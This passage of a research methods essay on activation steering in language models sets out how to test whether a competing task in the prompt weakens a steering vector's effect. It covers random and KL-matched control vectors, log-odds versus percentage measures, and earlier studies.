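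This pilot also shows whether the vector has an effect that a task could reduce. A vector that does nothing on any prompt can't reveal interference. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* reports that steering usually worked at only one or a few layers and had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

Each answer needs separate scores for the concept and fluency, plus a task score if the prompt sets a task. The most precise measure of the concept is the log-odds between two prepared openings, one about the bridge and one about something else, with the same pair used after every prompt. Since a steered model may write neither opening, a judge should also rate some complete answers.

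### Choosing the controls

Random control vectors show how much of an effect comes from the size of the added vector rather than its direction. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five for each combination of model and behaviour, scaled to the length of the steering vector and kept the same for all questions and answer formats. The researchers subtract each control's effect on a question from the steering vector's effect on that question. With the original answer format, the average standardised effect was between 4.84 and 5.06 for all five controls, so the choice of random vector barely mattered. With a reversed answer format, however, the effect was about zero. Using different answer formats for task-free prompts and task prompts could therefore produce a difference that looks like interference.

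Shih and colleagues found in Qwen that directions for other tasks can work as well as the intended one, so random vectors aren't enough by themselves as controls. The controls should also include vectors for unrelated concepts, such as a bakery or a famous tower.

Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead match vectors by their side effect on neutral text:

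K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) over neutral sentences

Here p₀ and p₁ are the model's probabilities for the next token without and with steering. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart these probabilities are and is zero if steering doesn't change them. Sadeghi and Becker calculated K on 200 sentences from an ordinary text collection and compared the vectors at strengths that gave the same K.

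In the full design, the researcher should match K on neutral sentences from outside the experiment. If the researcher instead matched K separately on the cake prompts and the task-free prompts, and the cake request made the model harder to disturb, the vector would get a larger dose on the cake prompts, which could hide the interference. Sadeghi and Becker also warn that two vectors with the same K on neutral text may still disrupt a particular task by different amounts, so the researcher still needs the task score.

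Their results are also a reason to test more than one target vector for each concept. The direction that best detected truthfulness moved the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did, at the same K. Someone who tested only the detecting direction might attribute its weaker effect to the concept rather than to the choice of vector.

### The interaction

The interaction is the steering effect Δm without a task minus the effect with one:

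I(α) = Δm(α, task-free) − Δm(α, task)

It is zero if the vector adds the same amount to the log-odds with and without the task. A positive value means the vector adds less when the task is present, and a negative value means it adds more. The researcher calculates it separately for each strength and each of the three kinds of task prompt.

Controls can considerably change the estimated interference. Suppose the bridge vector raises the log-odds by 3 on task-free prompts and by 1 on cake prompts, so the interaction is 2. If the control vectors raise them by 0.8 and 0.1 on average, the effects specific to the bridge direction are 2.2 and 0.9, and the interaction falls to 1.3. About a third of the apparent interference arose because adding any vector shifts the log-odds more on task-free prompts.

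### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations make different predictions about the threshold (the strength at which the behaviour reaches 50%), the slope (the change in log-odds per unit of strength) and what happens as the answer goes on. The last row covers the possibility that later layers remove unusual activations regardless of the prompt.

| Explanation | Threshold | Slope | Later in the answer |
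|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and vector add up | Higher with a competing task, but only by as much as the lower baseline requires | The same for all four kinds of prompt | The vector keeps its effect if the preceding text is the same |
| The task pulls the model back | Higher than the lower baseline requires | Shallower with a competing task | The vector loses effect, but only with a competing task |
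| The direction is the limit | None at usable strengths, even without a task | Close to zero, or positive on some inputs and negative on others, for every kind of prompt | Little effect to lose |
| Later layers remove any unusual activation | Higher for every kind of prompt | Shallow at low strengths for every kind of prompt | The same with and without a task |

Suppose the log-odds of bridge talk are −2 on a task-free prompt and −6 on the cake prompt, and the vector adds 1.5 per unit of strength. If the effects add up, the threshold is 2 / 1.5 ≈ 1.3 on the task-free prompt and 6 / 1.5 = 4 on the cake prompt. If the task also halves the slope to 0.75, the threshold on the cake prompt rises to 6 / 0.75 = 8.

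The text may become incoherent long before the steering strength reaches the threshold, so the slope is usually more informative. It can be measured at low strengths, where the log-odds still rise linearly and the answers are readable. The slope also gives the best evidence about the direction. If as many inputs move the wrong way on task-free prompts as in Braun's tests, a competing task can't be the main cause.

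Recovery during the answer is harder to measure because the two kinds of prompt soon lead to different text. A steered answer to "Write anything you like" may still be about the bridge after ten sentences, while the answer to the cake question has returned to eggs and flour. This earlier text would then influence what the model writes next. The researcher can remove this difference by inserting the same passage about the bridge after both prompts and letting the model continue, with and without the vector. This extends the matched-prefix test by McKenzie and colleagues to prompts without a task.

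The same experiment could clarify what the 26 restart-related latents respond to. In 146 answers with a restart, these latents were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in answers without a restart, and 2.1 times as active after the correction. If they respond to a mismatch with the task, they should be much less active when the same bridge passage follows a task-free prompt, whereas removing the task should make little difference if they respond to odd text in general.

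### Why percentages can mislead

The largest trap is to compare percentages. Here the vector adds exactly 3 to the log-odds on both prompts:

| | Task-free prompt | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds without steering | −2 (12%) | −6 (0.2%) |
| Log-odds with steering | 1 (73%) | −3 (5%) |
| Change in log-odds | 3 | 3 |
| Change in percentage points | 61 | 4.5 |

In percentage points, the task seems to have removed more than nine tenths of the effect. In log-odds, the interaction is zero.

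Percentages can also hide interference. Suppose a model shows a behaviour 88% of the time on a task-free prompt, and steering adds 3 to the log-odds, raising the rate to 99%. When the prompt sets a task, the behaviour starts at 27%, and steering adds only 0.5 to the log-odds, raising the rate to 38%. Both increases are about 11 points, but the vector has lost five sixths of its effect on the log-odds.

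The researcher has to calculate the change in log-odds for each prompt and then average the changes. Converting average percentages to log-odds instead can make the vector's effect look smaller than it is. Suppose that half of the cake prompts start at log-odds of −10 and half at −2, and that the vector adds 3 to each. The average chance of a bridge mention rises from 6.0% to 36.6%, which is a rise in log-odds from −2.8 to −0.5. Nothing interfered with the vector, but it seems to add only 2.2 because the prompts that started at −10 contribute almost nothing to either average.

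This is difficult with sampled answers when the behaviour is rare. If 0.25% of answers mention the bridge, there is a 78% chance that none of 100 sampled answers will. Estimating the log-odds with a standard error of 0.3 would take about 4,500 answers. Prepared openings avoid this problem because the model's probabilities can be read directly.

### Problems with task-free prompts

A prompt to a chat model is never free of a task. "Write anything you like" is still a request, and the model has been trained to answer requests helpfully. The software that formats the conversation may also add instructions. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the only prompt was "Write a long story", but the template for the OLMo model inserted a default system message. Sadeghi and Becker left out the chat template. This removes such messages but gives a chat model input in a format that was rare in the later stages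 of its training.

Even on a task-free prompt, a model favors some outputs over others, as happened with the neutral code prompts of Rahman and colleagues. A low baseline for bridges on such a prompt could likewise reflect a strong tendency to write poems about autumn.

An empty prompt removes the request but is an even more unusual input. The model may respond with a question about what the user wants or with a fragment of training text. If steering then has less effect, the cause could be the unusual input rather than the missing task. There are also far fewer ways to word a task-free prompt than a request for a recipe. A researcher can sample hundreds of answers to one task-free prompt, but this measures variation between answers and gives little evidence about whether another wording would produce the same result.

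Some behaviours can't appear without a task. A model can't refuse unless someone asks for something, flatter an opinion the user hasn't given, or put a verb into the past tense if there is no verb. For these behaviours, the best substitute for a task-free test is a task that permits the steered behaviour without favouring it, such as the code prompts that leave the choice of library open. Comparing this task with a competing one measures the effect of an opposing request, but doesn't show what would happen without any task.

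Finally, almost any steering vector can change text that has few constraints. In the story experiment, the random direction at the highest strength lowered the share of events that changed a relationship between characters from about 41% to 33%. If we treat these shares as probabilities, the log-odds fell by about a third of a unit. The same shift from a baseline of −6 would lower the rate from 0.25% to 0.18%, which is too small a change to notice. A test that reported percentages could therefore make random vectors appear to work on task-free prompts and do nothing under a task.

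Sadeghi and Becker found something similar with factual questions. They sorted three models' wrong answers by how often the model repeated them in five further attempts, then steered the models towards saying they didn't know. Steering raised the share of "don't know" responses by 18 to 44 percentage points when a model had repeated its wrong answer at most twice, but by only 2 to 5 points when it had repeated it at least four times. A random direction with the same side effect on neutral text also moved the uncertain answers more, though by only 1 to 9 points. They conclude that uncertain answers "give way to any push".

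The vector may have shifted the log-odds equally in both groups. Sadeghi and Becker recorded only the model's most likely answer, so they would have missed any shift too small to change it. Uncertain answers were presumably closer to changing. A task-free prompt may leave a model similarly uncertain, since many different openings are about equally likely.

### Removing the task by degrees

A partial remedy for these problems is to weaken the task in steps and measure the slope at each one. The numbers in this example are invented:

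| Prompt | Log-odds without steering | Slope if the effects add up | Slope if the task interferes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write anything you like." | −2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "Write something about food." | −3.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| "Write something about sponge cake." | −4.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| "How do I bake a sponge cake?" | −6 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| "Give me a sponge cake recipe and nothing else." | −7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

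All five prompts use the chat format and ask for text, so the format can't easily explain a difference between them. A steady fall in the slope would be more convincing than a single gap between a recipe and an empty prompt, because it wouldn't depend on one strange input. If the slope dropped only at the last step, the words "and nothing else" would be the likely cause.

The number of examples in the prompt can serve the same purpose. In the persona experiments behind the belief dynamics equation, every example supported the steered behaviour. A researcher could replace these with examples of an unrelated task, such as questions about baking followed by ordinary recipes, and increase their number from zero to strengthen the task in small steps.

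Weakening the task also makes the steered behaviour more likely before steering, so the slope might change because of the baseline rather than the task. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* gives a reason to suspect the baseline, because its vector helped whichever answer was already more likely. A researcher can check this by finding a task-free prompt with the same baseline as the recipe prompt. For example, the answer to "Write anything you like" could begin with "This morning in my garden", which makes a mention of a bridge less likely without setting a task. If the vector still has a steeper slope there than on the recipe prompt, the low baseline can't explain the difference.

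### Partial precedents

No published study seems to make the full comparison, but several have made parts of it. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, come closest to holding the intervention fixed while changing what the model has to do. They steered four models towards or away from risk, using the same vectors and strengths in two settings. In one, the model filled in a questionnaire about its personality or willingness to take risks. In the other, it played a game, deciding how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon as the risk of loss grew.

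The researchers compared each vector with eight random directions per model. They counted an effect only if it lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random directions, and read the results from the probabilities of the possible answers. The outcome depended on how they had built the vector:

| Source of the vector | Clear effects in the games | Clear effects on the questionnaires |
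|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers or personality profiles | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 tests | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

Vectors from the models' own choices had very large effects in the games, with a median of 42 standard deviations, so the games didn't prevent steering towards risk. Vectors from descriptions worked on the questionnaires but failed in the games, even when the researchers varied the strength from half to eight times the main setting, because they pointed in a direction that the models' choices hardly depended on. Someone who had tested only the description vectors would have found a large positive interaction, and it would have looked as if the games were blocking them.

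A positive interaction is therefore not enough to show interference, so the full design also needs a target vector built from activations recorded during the task. If that vector works on the cake prompt and the original one doesn't, the problem is the original direction. But a vector built from one task may not work well in another. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the vectors from one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other game.

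The vectors built from instructions seemed to work in both settings, but much of their effect in the games came from simple cues, mainly a preference for larger quantities, rather than from risk. When the researchers removed the parts of the vectors that matched these cues, only 32% of the effect remained. Similarly, a bridge vector might mostly favour place names, which a judge could mistake for the concept on some prompts but not others.

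Kocielnik and colleagues divide each effect by the spread of effects from random directions in the same setting. This makes questionnaires and games comparable, but it could distort the interaction. If a vector adds 3 to the log-odds in both settings, and the random effects have a spread of 1 in one and 0.3 in the other, the standardised effects are 3 and 10. The researchers found the same pattern in raw log-odds, so the scaling doesn't undermine their main result. However, neither setting was task-free, since a questionnaire also requires an answer.

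*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* provides the nearly task-free half of the comparison. The researchers generated 100 stories at each strength in each of four conditions: no vector, the vector added, the vector subtracted, and one random direction. Using the same random seeds in every condition removed some of the chance variation from the differences. At a strength setting of 16, adding the vector raised the share of events that changed a relationship by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. In a pilot with a Gemma model, steering in either direction lowered the share at high strengths, and every steered story was unreadable or incoherent at settings of 16 and above.

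The Gemma result shows that a vector can fail even when little competes with it. The vector failed although a probe could predict the next event at least as well in Gemma as in OLMo. The cause may be the direction, the layer or the way the researchers scaled the strength. The study didn't include a second prompt that set a competing task, so it doesn't show whether OLMo's successful vector would still have worked with such a prompt.

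Tan and colleagues measured slopes in logit difference, which is the right scale for the interaction, but all of their prompts were multiple-choice questions, so none was task-free. They measured how well a vector carries over to a new prompt by dividing its slope on that prompt by the slope of a vector built for that prompt. This ratio can't detect interference, because it would stay the same if the new prompt's request halved the effect of both vectors.

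Stolfo and colleagues added less of the steering vector when an instruction had already brought the model near the target level of activation. A smaller gain with the instruction present could therefore result from adding less of the vector.

The code experiments by Rahman and colleagues may be the easiest to extend, since they lack only log-odds measurements, norm-matched controls and prompts without a task. The line that imports a library is a natural place to measure the log-odds between two prepared answers, such as NumPy and CuPy.
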